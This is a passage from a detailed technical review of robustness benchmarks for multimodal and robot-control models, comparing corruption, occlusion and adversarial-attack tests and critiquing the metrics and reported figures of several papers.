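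The human results don't fit the definitions. Five people took the test, and the human baseline is their average score after removing the best and worst: 67.1% at low strength, 67.0% at mid and 67.2% at high. If the strongest damage really misled people, the last figure should be lower. Either the images did not mislead people as intended, or a baseline built from so few people, on different questions at each level, could not show the effect. The benchmark SCEVAL uses a more direct method, which is to have people check the damaged items.

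GPT-4o's score fell from 64.4% to 60.4% over the same three levels. Among the damage groups, it trailed people most on re-photographed images, scoring 53.3% against their 62.9%. On multiple choice, people scored 90.9%. The paper reports 73.5% for GPT-4o in this comparison, but the scores it lists by strength average 77.7%, so the gap is somewhere between 13 and 17 points.

People are not always so robust to degraded images. In *SpaceDG*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) posed 1,102 questions about distances, directions and sizes in indoor scenes, each tested clean and under nine kinds of degradation. Human accuracy fell from 80.4% to an average of 59.5%. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 63.1% to 56.7%, and it beat people under haze, motion blur and over-exposure. A severity scale based on human perception therefore depends on the task, because damage that leaves a chair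 recognisable can still make its distance hard to judge.

### The argument for isolating corruptions

BENCH-C uses 19 corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C, each at five severities. Sui and colleagues accept that mixed damage is more realistic, but object that it obscures the cause of a failure. If a model fails on a picture that is noisy, blurred and compressed, the cause could be any of the three or their combination.

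The objection is sound against a test made up only of mixtures, such as the one in *CLEAR* (2026). *CLEAR* presents a method for training a model on images with a single corruption each. Its final test applies three different corruptions in sequence, drawn at random from 16. The trained model averages 65.8% over six benchmarks, against 63.2% for the comparison model Bagel, and does better on five of the six. This is good evidence that training on single corruptions carries over to mixtures. But the average doesn't help identify which corruption caused a failure, because it covers random draws from 560 possible sets of three, before counting order.

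Attributing a drop in score to one condition requires two tests that differ only in that condition. Comparing clean images with noisy ones isolates the effect of noise, and so does comparing occluded images with images that are both occluded and noisy. In the earlier example, with scores of 90% clean, 80% under noise, 70% under occlusion and 61% under both, noise lowers the score by 10 points when the view is clear and by 9 when it is partly blocked. The effects of noise and occlusion can be separated because each was also tested alone, in what statisticians call a factorial design.

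BENCH-C's argument supports including single conditions in every test, but it doesn't justify leaving combinations out. Single-condition results alone are likely to tell users less than they need to know, because they show how much noise, for example, harms an otherwise perfect picture, and users may rarely have such pictures.

The number of images required is a better defence of testing one corruption at a time. BENCH-C already needs 849 × 19 × 5 = 80,655 damaged images per model. Testing every pair of different corruptions at every combination of severities would take about 3.6 million, even if each pair were applied in only one order. At a single severity, though, the 171 pairs would need 145,179 images, less than twice the present number. A smaller set of pairs chosen in advance would need even fewer.

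SpaceDG partly does this. Besides the nine single degradations, it has six mixtures, each combining one main degradation with milder versions of others. Calculating an interaction from these would require single-condition scores for the added degradations at the same milder strength, because a score for heavy haze, for example, can't replace one for light haze.

### From 4,000 questions to 849

Sui and colleagues think that most test questions reveal little about robustness, because models give the same answer however the image is damaged. They started with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks, balanced by type of task, and ran three small models on every corrupted version. For each corruption, they measured how much a model's answers varied across the five severities:

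$$\text{Gini} = \frac{1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2}{1-1/K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of answer options and $\pi_k$ is the share of the five answers that went to option $k$. If a model answers A three times and B twice on a question with four options, the result is (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) / 0.75 = 0.64. If it answers A every time, the result is 0. The question's discriminative power is the average of these results over corruptions and the three models.

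The researchers removed the questions with a value of zero, which left about 1,750. They ranked these by discriminative power plus a measure of how much each question's image and text differ from those already chosen, and kept the 849 with above-average scores.

This makes differences between models easier to see, but it also changes what the scores mean. BENCH-C selects questions on which small models' answers are unstable, and its averages give the most unstable questions extra weight. Qwen2.5-VL loses 11.5 points on BENCH-C, and would probably lose less on an ordinary mix of questions. The starting pool had about 200 questions per task, but after selection, web pages, image retrieval, maps, charts and science questions dominate. Some of these depend on small print, which may partly explain why blur does so much harm in BENCH-C.

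The formula also leaves out the clean image and compares only the five corrupted versions with each other. If the mildest glass blur changes a model's answer and the answer then stays the same up to the highest severity, the question scores zero for glass blur, just as it would if the blur had never changed the answer. This case is plausible, because VLM-RobustBench found that glass blur does damage even at low severity.

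### The Robustness Alignment Score

Accuracy measures only whether the top answer is correct. If the probability a model gives to the correct option falls from 90% to 60%, its accuracy stays the same, though more damage might make its answer wrong. BENCH-C's Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) uses the probabilities the model gives to all the options.

The score has two ingredients. Uncertainty, $\mathcal{S}$, is the entropy of the probabilities, scaled so that 0 means full certainty and 1 means that all options are equally likely. Calibration error, $\mathcal{C}$, is the distance between the probability of the chosen answer and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. Write $\Delta$ for the change from the clean image to the corrupted one, and $[z]_+$ for $z$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

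$$\text{RAS} = -\Delta\mathcal{C} - [\Delta\mathcal{C}]_+[-\Delta\mathcal{S}]_+ - [\Delta\mathcal{S}]_+[-\Delta\mathcal{C}]_+$$

In the example above, the calibration error rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so RAS is −0.3 even though the answer is still right. If the model had switched to a wrong answer with 90% confidence, the error would have risen to 0.9 and RAS would have been −0.8. The second term is an extra penalty for becoming more certain while calibration gets worse, and the third is for becoming less certain while calibration improves.

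Calculating RAS requires the model's probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. The 2026 revision estimates them by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often each answer appears. On 100 questions with Qwen3-VL-Plus, this method gave a RAS of −0.036, compared with −0.037 from the real probabilities.

Across the 13 models in the main test, Qwen2.5-VL has the highest accuracy on corrupted images (55.2%) and the worst RAS. Sui and colleagues interpret this as hidden damage behind answers that survive corruption. But Qwen2.5-VL also has the largest drop in accuracy, so the damage is visible without RAS. In the revision's table, eight of the 13 models have the same rank by accuracy drop as by RAS, and the other five differ by at most two places. RAS therefore adds little to the accuracy drop for ranking models. It is more useful for individual questions, where it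 can distinguish a confident mistake from a hesitant one.

Qwen2.5-VL loses more points than Emu3, but it holds up better when the loss is measured as a share of each model's margin over guessing. Emu3, the weakest model on clean images, loses only 4.1 points, but it starts at 35.2%. If guessing gives about 25%, Emu3 has lost 40% of its margin, while Qwen2.5-VL has lost 28%.

The RAS values also changed between versions of the paper. Qwen2.5-VL's went from −0.129 to −0.118 and mPLUG-Owl3's from −0.059 to −0.049, while the drops in accuracy stayed the same. RAS figures should therefore be cited with the version they come from.

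### When damage seems to help

BENCH-C's mildest severity level raised accuracy in 28 of the 247 model-corruption pairs. RAS was negative in all 28, and Sui and colleagues conclude that the gains are mostly illusory and that support for the answers weakened even as accuracy rose.

The gains are fragile. The largest was 1.3 points, for Falcon2 under a slight change in brightness, where 40 answers changed from wrong to right and 29 from right to wrong. If each of those 69 changes were equally likely to go either way, a net gain at least that large would occur about one time in nine. With 247 pairings, a few such results are unsurprising.

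The evidence that support weakened is more mixed than the 28-out-of-28 result suggests. The two penalty terms in RAS can only lower the score, so changes that cancel out across questions still produce a negative average score. Suppose calibration error rises by 0.2 and uncertainty falls by 0.2 on one question, and the reverse happens on another. The average changes are zero, but RAS averages −0.04. Mean calibration error actually fell in eight of the 28 cases, and in five of those, uncertainty fell too. The claim that support weakened is better founded for the other 20 cases.

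Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, that some models do better on pictures that look worse to people. They applied noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures, LLaVA-v1.5's score rose from 23.3% to between 24.1% and 24.8% under each of the five. LLaVA-v1.6's score rose from 26.5% to 30.7% in fog but fell under both kinds of blur.

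The newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B shows almost none of this. It scores 61.6% on clean MathVista images, the same in fog, and between 52.9% and 57.5% under the other four kinds of damage. On TextVQA, where the model must read text in the picture, every kind of damage lowers every model's score in the main comparison, and defocus blur takes Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 77.9% to 54.2%. The paradox mostly appears where a weak model gets little even from the clean picture.

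Xing and colleagues propose that damage helps a model concentrate on the relevant part of the image. In LLaVA-v1.5, attention does become more concentrated as the damage increases, but the evidence that it concentrates on the relevant part is an illustration from a single question. Some of the scores also look like errors. Two Phi models have the same scores with fog as with clean images in every column, as if the images had no fog. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores exactly 0% on ScienceQA's picture questions whichever restoration software is used to clean up the images. Random guessing would do better on multiple choice, so a fault in the test is more likely than a failure of restoration.

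R-Bench reports a similar effect, with one model answering short questions better at high strength than at mid strength. R-Bench uses different questions at each strength, so easier questions at high strength could explain the result.

### "Adversarial" tests without an attacker

Another problem is that a test's name can overstate what the test does. In *Robust-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to identify the damage in a picture, describe its effect and reason about what the undamaged picture would show. They report results on ordinary benchmarks under the heading of adversarial robustness. However, they applied random degradations such as blur, compression, darkness and watermarks, at 25%, 50% and 100% intensity, and did not search for changes that would make this particular model fail.

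This is therefore a corruption test. The results at full intensity would be remarkable for a strong attack and are ordinary for random damage:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, clean to 100% | Drop | Robust-R1, clean to 100% | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB | 80.6% to 74.5% | 6.1 | 81.4% to 75.4% | 6.1 |
| MMStar | 54.7% to 48.7% | 6.1 | 56.9% to 49.5% | 7.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 65.2% to 60.7% | 4.6 | 67.7% to 63.3% | 4.5 |

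Robust-R1 is more accurate than its base model on both clean and damaged images. The paper also claims a "markedly smaller performance drop" than all the models it compares, but these figures do not support that. The drop is about the same on two benchmarks and larger on the third.

Robust-R1's training images contain mixtures of degradations. The formula for generating them takes a list of degradation types with an intensity for each, and Tang and colleagues describe adding several at random to one picture. They describe the test images only as having "multi-type, multi-level" degradations. That could mean several degradations in each picture, which would be a combined test, or one per picture drawn from several types, which would be a set of single-condition tests. Readers cannot tell which it was from the scores alone.

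The paper could have settled both points in two sentences, one on whether anyone used the model's answers or gradients to choose the changes, and if so within what limit, and the other on the number and order of changes applied to each test image.

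## Occlusion tests on charts and robots

Occlusion removes evidence from one place, whereas noise affects the whole picture, so the amount hidden does not determine how hard a question becomes. For example, a question might be about Spain in a bar chart of sales in ten countries. A patch over 5% of the chart makes no difference if it falls in an empty corner, but it makes the question unanswerable if it covers Spain's bar and label.

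The effect of occlusion also depends on the question. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed furniture in front of target objects in simulated rooms. When less than 5% of a lamp is in view, a model can still answer whether the lamp is visible, but it should answer "cannot determine" when asked whether the lamp stands left of the sofa. For partly hidden objects, the researchers kept only questions that human reviewers could still answer. As the target disappeared, the eight models they tested declined to answer only slightly more often, and not consistently.

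Unanswerable items are common in occlusion tests when nobody filters them out. Annotators for *Modality Fault Lines* accepted 97.8% of noisy images as interpretable but only 53.0% of occluded ones.

### Masks on charts

*Losing the Plot* (Shin, Sampson and colleagues, 2025) introduced CHART-NOISe and tested three commercial models on 100 charts with one question each. Each question lists five statements, and the model has to find the false one. The format comes from South Korea's university entrance exam.

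The researchers masked the charts in four patterns, hiding at most 7% of the image. The "core" pattern targets areas where text-recognition software finds labels or where an image network's attention is concentrated. The other three hide a solid block, scattered grid cells or the corners, regardless of content.

| Condition | ChatGPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | 76% | 88% |
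| Core | 60% | 65% | 76% |
| Solid block | 67% | 68% | 87% |
| Grid | 63% | 73% | 83% |
| Corners | 67% | 69% | 86% |

The targeted mask lowers scores by 10 to 12 points and the other three by 1 to 8, although all four hide similar areas. Each point is one question, so the order of the three untargeted patterns probably means little. Even for Claude, the targeted mask and the solid block differ by only three questions. The targeted mask lowers scores the most for all three models, which is better evidence that targeting matters.

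The 7% limit keeps the charts realistic, but some questions may still become unanswerable. If a mask covers the number that disproves a statement, a careful reader can still find the false statement by confirming the other four. If it also covers a number needed to check one of those four, the reader has to guess. Shin and colleagues report no human scores on the masked charts, so any reader might also lose some of the 10 to 12 points. The models' answers could still have mentioned that part of the chart was missing, but they rarely did.

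The researchers also applied ten corruptions to the charts, at levels 2 and 4 of ImageNet-C's five severities. At the higher level, defocus blur lowered ChatGPT-4o's score from 70% to 54% and Gemini's from 88% to 50%, much larger drops than any mask caused. JPEG compression lowered Gemini's score by only 3 points. Some of these figures look unreliable because, at the higher level, Claude and Gemini have identical results for contrast, Gaussian blur and impulse noise, including the number of times each model reported poor image quality. A copying error seems likely, in which case at least one model's figures are wrong for those three corruptions.

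Shin and colleagues describe CHART-NOISe as unifying corruption and occlusion, but it only includes both in one dataset. They report no result for a chart that is both corrupted and masked.

Such a test would be informative because charts often show the same fact twice. A reader can get Spain's sales from the number printed above the bar or from the bar's height against the axis. Blur may make the number illegible but leave the height readable, while a mask over the axis hides the scale but leaves the number legible. A model can therefore still find the answer under either change alone, but not when both are applied. If models use both routes, their accuracy under the combined changes could fall below all three baselines.

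### Hiding objects from a robot

Robot tests show this kind of redundancy more directly. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows instructions such as "open the top drawer and put the bowl inside". Vision-language-action models control the arm by turning camera images and an instruction into movements. Their score is the success rate, the share of attempts in which they complete the task.

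*LIBERO-Occ*, from June 2026, adds an object to the scene on the line between the main camera and the target. Of its 2,000 scenes, 900 hide the object that the arm must handle, 750 hide the destination and 350 hide both. These are the success rates with the main camera alone:

| Model | Clean | All occluded scenes | Object hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 88.3% | 57.1% | 47.8% | 81.9% | 28.0% |
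| π0 | 89.3% | 49.3% | 40.8% | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8% | 48.0% | 35.2% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| OpenVLA | 92.7% | 40.7% | 28.9% | 67.5% | 13.4% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 67.9% | 9.7% |

UniVLA has the lowest success rate in clean scenes and the highest in occluded ones. For every model, hiding the object lowers success far more than hiding the destination, probably because gripping a bowl takes more precision than putting it down. Hiding both lowers success the most, even though only 12% of those scenes count as heavily occluded, compared with 26% of scenes where only the object is hidden and 30% where only the destination is.

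The last column applies one kind of change to two places, so it is not a combined test, although it looks like one. It also uses different scenes from the other columns, so comparing it with a baseline would mix the effect of occlusion with differences between tasks.

Another comparison in *LIBERO-Occ* comes closer to measuring an interaction. The robot also has a wrist camera, which can see things hidden from the main camera. Removing the wrist view lowers the models' scores by 2.2 to 8.3 points in clean scenes and by 22.1 to 45.5 points in occluded ones. Under the additive baseline, the drop would be the same in both. It is at least 13.8 points larger in occluded scenes for every model, because each camera helps make up for what the other can't see. Losing the wrist view and blocking the main view together therefore lower scores by much more than the separate drops predict.

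*LIBERO-Occ* defines its severity labels relative to each of LIBERO's four task groups. It ranks the scenes in a group by how much of the target is hidden, then labels the lowest quarter light, the middle half medium and the highest quarter heavy. A target that is 85% hidden therefore counts as medium in the "Spatial" group but heavy in the "Goal" group.

To check that each task remained possible, the researchers replayed the arm movements from the original demonstration and kept only scenes where these still completed the task. This shows that the new object doesn't block the arm, but not that the bowl can still be located from the picture, because the replay doesn't use the picture. They also discarded scenes where the target was almost invisible, which helps, but seeing only a sliver of the bowl may not be enough to locate it.

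*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) seems to contradict these results. Its masks cover 25% to 100% of the object or the destination in the camera images, yet π0.5 succeeds in 93.4% of attempts with the object masked and 95.7% with the destination masked. Masking the gripper and the points of contact cuts its success rate to 47.5%.

π0.5's high success under masking may come more from having learned where objects usually are than from an ability to cope with missing evidence. When another object occupies the target's usual place, the model succeeds only 22.3% of the time.

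Memory can't fully explain the gap between the two benchmarks, though, because LIBERO-Occ also starts from LIBERO's original layouts. LIBERO-Occ adds unfamiliar objects and omits the wrist view, whereas LIBERO-VPro provides both views and varies the point in the task at which the target is masked. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, and the published results do not separate their effects.

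### Random patches among 22 disturbances

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared occlusion with 21 other disturbances, including image noise, typing errors in the instruction and delayed motor commands. It tested seven models on 40 LIBERO tasks, running each task five times at each of three disturbance strengths. Each model therefore had 600 runs per disturbance and 200 clean runs.

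The occlusion is a randomly placed polygon covering 10%, 20% or 40% of the whole image. LIBERO-Occ instead measures how much of the target is hidden. A bowl that fills 2% of the image can be completely hidden by the smallest polygon or fully visible with the largest.

Under occlusion, the models keep on average 32.7% of their clean success, the lowest figure for any of the 22 disturbances. Individual models range from 22.8% to 44.2%. The next lowest average is 39.1%, for noise in the robot's reading of its gripper position. The ranking depends on the strength chosen for each disturbance and does not hold for every model. For example, π0.5 keeps 44.2% under occlusion but only about 34% under motion blur or defocus blur.

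Occlusion may not account for all of the loss. π0.5 falls from 97.0% to 74.5% under barely visible JPEG compression (quality 90), and it scores no higher than 76% under any of the 22 disturbances at their mildest strength. Yet it reaches 93% with five extra objects in the scene, the strongest setting of that disturbance. Running the disturbance software at zero strength would test whether something else about the disturbed runs is lowering the scores. If 74.5% is the fairer starting point, π0.5 keeps 57% of its success under occlusion.

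Averaged over all disturbances, the top two and bottom two models keep their clean-run ranks, but CogACT rises from fifth to third. It passes GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, which each led it by one point in clean runs, or two runs out of 200. The gap between GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA is more informative, because both succeed in 95% of clean runs but score 57.4% and 49.7% under disturbance.

Each disturbed run in LIBERO-MOR has exactly one disturbance, and Chen and colleagues leave compound disturbances to future work. LIBERO-Plus, another benchmark built on LIBERO, does test pairs of disturbances.

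### Robustness to noise did not carry over

Work on image classifiers had already shown that good results on corruptions can coexist with worse results on occlusion. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured whether training a network on one change helps it with another. They trained three copies of the same network: $m_1$ with corruption $c_1$ added to half its images, $m_2$ with $c_2$ added in the same way, and a standard copy with neither. Write $R_c^m$ for the fraction of its clean accuracy that network $m$ keeps under $c$. The overlapping score is

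$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other change divided by the benefit of training on the change being tested. Suppose the standard network keeps 50% of its accuracy under noise, a network trained on noise keeps 90%, and one trained on blur keeps 70%. Blur training therefore gives half the benefit of noise training on noisy images. If noise training on blurred images gives 30% of the benefit of blur training, the overlapping score is the average of 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.4.

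Two changes did not overlap with any of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. "Border" paints over a frame around the image, and "obstruction" covers a randomly placed square that makes up 5% to 29% of the picture. The researchers tested four networks that do better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The ResNet-50 had corruption errors of 53% on border and 63% on obstruction. Three of the four networks did worse on both. DeepAugment, for example, had errors of 60% and 72%. The fourth, AugMix, had errors of 50% and 63%.

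These are older classifiers, so large multimodal models may not behave the same way. The overlapping score also doesn't predict what happens when one image has both changes. A score of zero means that training on one change doesn't help with the other. It isn't a reason to prefer the additive baseline, because the two changes could still cause failures on the same images.

### What an occlusion report has to state

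A report needs to give the size of the occlusion as a share of both the image and the relevant object or text. If it uses labels such as "heavy", it needs to give the numbers behind them.

A report also has to state whether the occlusion covers evidence the model needs, such as the label that answers the question or the object to be grasped, or is placed at random. For a robot, it has to state which cameras are occluded and at what point in the task.

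The shape and fill of a mask matter because they can reveal what it hides. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked seven models whether a named object was in a picture after blacking it out. With only the object's own pixels blacked out, the models answered yes in 67% to 94% of cases, compared with 44% to 84% when the whole rectangle around it was blacked out. A glove-shaped mask, for example, is good evidence that the picture contained a glove, but the rectangle also hides more of the surroundings, so shape may not explain the entire difference.

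The evidence on fill is less direct. When "unknown" was an allowed answer, Gemma 3 chose it for 9% of questions when black covered three-quarters of the image, and for 78% when the researchers blended the whole image with noise at 75% strength. This comparison does not isolate the fill, because the noise left a faint trace of everything while the black left a quarter of the image intact. But it suggests that a model's response depends on what the damage looks like. Shin and colleagues do not specify the fill of their chart masks, so another team could get different scores with masks of the same size in the same places.

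A report needs to state who checked that each item was still answerable, and how. The simplest check is to have people answer the occluded questions without seeing the answer key. Items they can't answer belong in a separate group, where "cannot determine" is the correct reply. The report should also give the number of items removed at each occlusion strength, because the strongest occlusion removes the most items and those that remain are likely to be easier.

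## Image encoders trained against attacks and tested on ordinary damage

Laugros and colleagues showed that training a classifier on one kind of damage may not help it with another. Developers also train image encoders to withstand adversarial attacks, but multimodal models that score well under attack often do not score well under corruption, most clearly in fog and at low contrast, so an attack test cannot reliably replace a corruption test.

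### How an encoder is trained against attacks

Most of this work starts from CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders trained to give similar outputs for a picture and its caption. The LLaVA models use CLIP's image encoder.

Training against attacks repeats two steps. The developers search for the permitted change that does most harm to the current encoder, then adjust the encoder so that it copes with the changed picture:

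$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the encoder's adjustable weights, $x'$ is the changed picture, $L$ measures how wrong the output is, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on the change. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon = 4/255$ lets the attacker change each value by at most 4.

The encoder then has to work with a language model. FARE and Sim-CLIP are versions of CLIP's encoder, fine-tuned against attacks on ImageNet images, that can replace the original in a finished model. The replacement works only if its outputs stay close to the original's, which limits how far the training can go. FARE's training makes only two passes through the data.

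In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) avoided that limit. They took encoders that other researchers had trained against attacks, first on web-scale collections of pictures and text and then on ImageNet. They trained LLaVA's connector and language model to work with these encoders. Their main model, Robust-LLaVA-G, has an image encoder with a billion parameters, compared with 304 million for CLIP's.

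### Attack and corruption scores for the same encoders

The attacks in *Robust-LLaVA* assume that the attacker can compute the model's gradients. They run on 500 pictures per dataset, for 100 steps against several correct answers in turn. Pictures on which they fail go through a second, more precise round. The captioning test uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and its score is CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human ones and can exceed 100.

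For corruption, the researchers applied ImageNet-C's 15 types. The last column averages the percentage falls in CIDEr between severity 1 and severity 5.

| Encoder | Clean | Attack, 4 steps | Attack, 8 steps | Mean fall under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 24% |
| FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 52% |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 34.6 | 15.0 | 49% |
| Robust-LLaVA-G | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 34% |

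CLIP fails almost completely under attack but has the smallest average drop under corruption. FARE loses more than half its score on 11 of the 15 corruptions and Sim-CLIP on eight, while CLIP does so only on glass blur. Among the three encoders trained against attacks, Robust-LLaVA-G does best on both tests, so the two kinds of robustness can improve together. But it has a larger encoder and far more training data than the other two, and either could explain its lead.

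The average hides large differences between corruptions:

| Corruption | CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | Robust-LLaVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 31.2% | 94.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Fog | 14.5% | 84.3% | 82.0% | 56.7% |
| Defocus blur | 26.6% | 61.4% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| Snow | 13.6% | 50.2% | 47.7% | 25.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9% | 55.7% | 49.1% | 27.9% |
| Glass blur | 58.9% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 48.6% |
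| JPEG compression | 10.7% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.2% |

All three attack-trained encoders hold up better than CLIP under JPEG compression, but all three collapse when contrast is low. Assuming the mildest contrast change did not raise Robust-LLaVA-G's score above its clean level, the model scored below 5 CIDEr points under the most severe one. It keeps 47 points under an attack of eight steps, so the severe contrast change harms it far more than a change computed to fool it. CLIP loses less than a third of its score on the same low-contrast images, so they are not simply unreadable.

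One plausible reason is that lower contrast shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels. An encoder trained to ignore small differences, because an attacker might have added them, may then also ignore the picture's content. The experiments don't test this explanation.

Like the sensitivity measure that Qiu and colleagues used, these percentages leave out the damage already done at severity 1, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose one encoder scores 100 on clean images, 50 at severity 1 and 45 at severity 5, while another scores 100, 95 and 60. From severity 1 to severity 5, the first falls by 10% and the second by 37%, yet the second scores higher at both. *Robust-LLaVA* gives no absolute scores for corrupted images, so readers can't check whether this affects the ranking. Some figures may also contain copying errors. For example, FARE's falls for defocus blur and motion blur are identical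 to two decimal places.

Only captioning scores fall by more than half. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the mean fall is 13% for CLIP, 18% for FARE and Sim-CLIP, and 14% for Robust-LLaVA-G. On OKVQA, whose questions also require outside knowledge, no fall exceeds 43%. A model can often guess an answer from the wording of a question, but it needs the picture to write a caption. An attacker, however, can push accuracy below the level of guessing, and a four-step attack cuts CLIP's accuracy on VQAv2 from 75.7% to 0.5%. Question-answering accuracy is therefore likely to exaggerate the difference between attacks and corruptions, so comparing encoders within each test is safer.

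Malik and colleagues suggest that FARE and Sim-CLIP do badly because fine-tuning weakened CLIP's ability to handle varied pictures. That is plausible, but the fine-tuning both added attacks and narrowed the data to ImageNet. Separating the effects of these two changes would require corruption scores for a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on the same ImageNet pictures without attacks, which the paper's corruption tables don't include.

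### Attack scores depend on the attack

*Robust-LLaVA* also shows how much a weak attack can inflate a model's robustness score. Its weaker attack uses one correct answer and no second round. With a limit of eight steps, CLIP's accuracy on VQAv2 is 33.8% under this attack and 0% under the stronger one. FARE's caption score is 46.7 under the weaker attack and 18.0 under the stronger. Setting the weaker attack's results beside the corruption results would make CLIP look moderately robust to both attacks and corruption.

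An attacker also needs only one weak component. Adding CLIP's encoder to the one from Robust-LLaVA-G raised the model's clean caption score from 110.4 to 125.9, almost CLIP's level, but lowered its score under the weaker attack with a limit of four steps from 93.2 to 18.1. The extra encoder might well help with corrupted pictures, since CLIP performs much better in fog, but *Robust-LLaVA* has no corruption results for the pair.

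### The 2026 study and its corruption tables

The most recent of these experiments, in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), compared eight image encoders in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. They used 500 pictures from each of two captioning and four question-answering datasets, with attack limits of four and eight steps.

Their preferred encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as CLIP's. Its developers trained it against attacks on web-scale pictures with text and left out the final ImageNet stage. These are the averages over the captioning and question-answering datasets, with the stronger attack at eight steps:

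| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with further attack training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L scores 28.5 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points higher than FARE under attack, and it is also better on clean pictures. It also beats two larger encoders that did go through the ImageNet stage. This fits the idea that narrow fine-tuning removes some of an encoder's ability, although the encoders compared differ in size.

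For the last row, the researchers kept the image encoder fixed and trained the connector and language model on attacked pictures, using three search steps per picture and a limit of 4/255. Under attack, this raises the caption score by 1.9 CIDEr points and question accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, but it lowers both scores on clean pictures. The same procedure fails with CLIP's ordinary encoder. The clean caption score falls from 100.3 to 54.8, clean question accuracy falls from 54.6% to 36.6%, and the model still has almost no resistance to the stronger attack. The rest of the model apparently can't repair features that the attack has destroyed in the encoder.

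The paper's corruption tables, which should have shown whether these gains extend to ordinary damage, repeat the figures from *Robust-LLaVA* digit for digit on all three datasets. At least one of the two papers must have mislabelled the 45 numbers in the last column. The newer paper labels them AdvXLCLIP-L, but in 2025 *Robust-LLaVA* labelled them Robust-LLaVA-H, a model whose encoder is about twice the size and did go through the ImageNet stage.

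The columns for FARE are also unchanged, although Malik and colleagues say they retrained FARE at a higher image resolution for the 2026 study, and its clean COCO score in that study is 108.7 instead of 117.3. The paper is therefore good evidence about attacks but doesn't provide a second measurement of the effects of corruption. AdvXLCLIP-L's performance on images with fog or low contrast remains unknown.

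### Why attack and noise robustness were expected to improve together

An older argument predicts that the two should go together. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from the set of all pictures that a classifier gets wrong. Testing with random noise measures how much of the region around a clean picture this set fills, while an attack looks for its nearest point. If the boundary of the set is flat, as it is for a linear model, the error rate under noise determines the distance to that nearest point:

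$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, $\mu$ is the error rate under that noise, and $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $\mu$ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% this point is −2.33, so noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ implies an error at distance 0.23.

A small CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Adding noise of strength 0.1 to each typically moves the picture a total distance of about $0.1\times\sqrt{3072} = 5.5$, some 24 times the distance to the nearest error. Most of that movement is in directions that don't affect the answer, whereas an attack moves the picture directly toward the boundary where the answer changes. A model that is 99% accurate on very noisy pictures can therefore be easy to attack, and moving the boundary farther away should help against both noise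 and attacks.

Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found most pictures close to the linear prediction. Training against attacks made the CIFAR-10 classifier better under both noise and attack. Training on noise also made it somewhat harder to attack. Both methods raised the average score across 14 of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, excluding Gaussian noise.

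But their results include large exceptions. Under the most severe contrast change, the attack-trained classifier was 55.3% accurate, while the ordinary one was 85.7% accurate. The results for fog were similar. For a handwritten-digit classifier, training against attacks increased resistance to small changes but didn't improve accuracy under noise, because the classifier's error boundary was far from flat.

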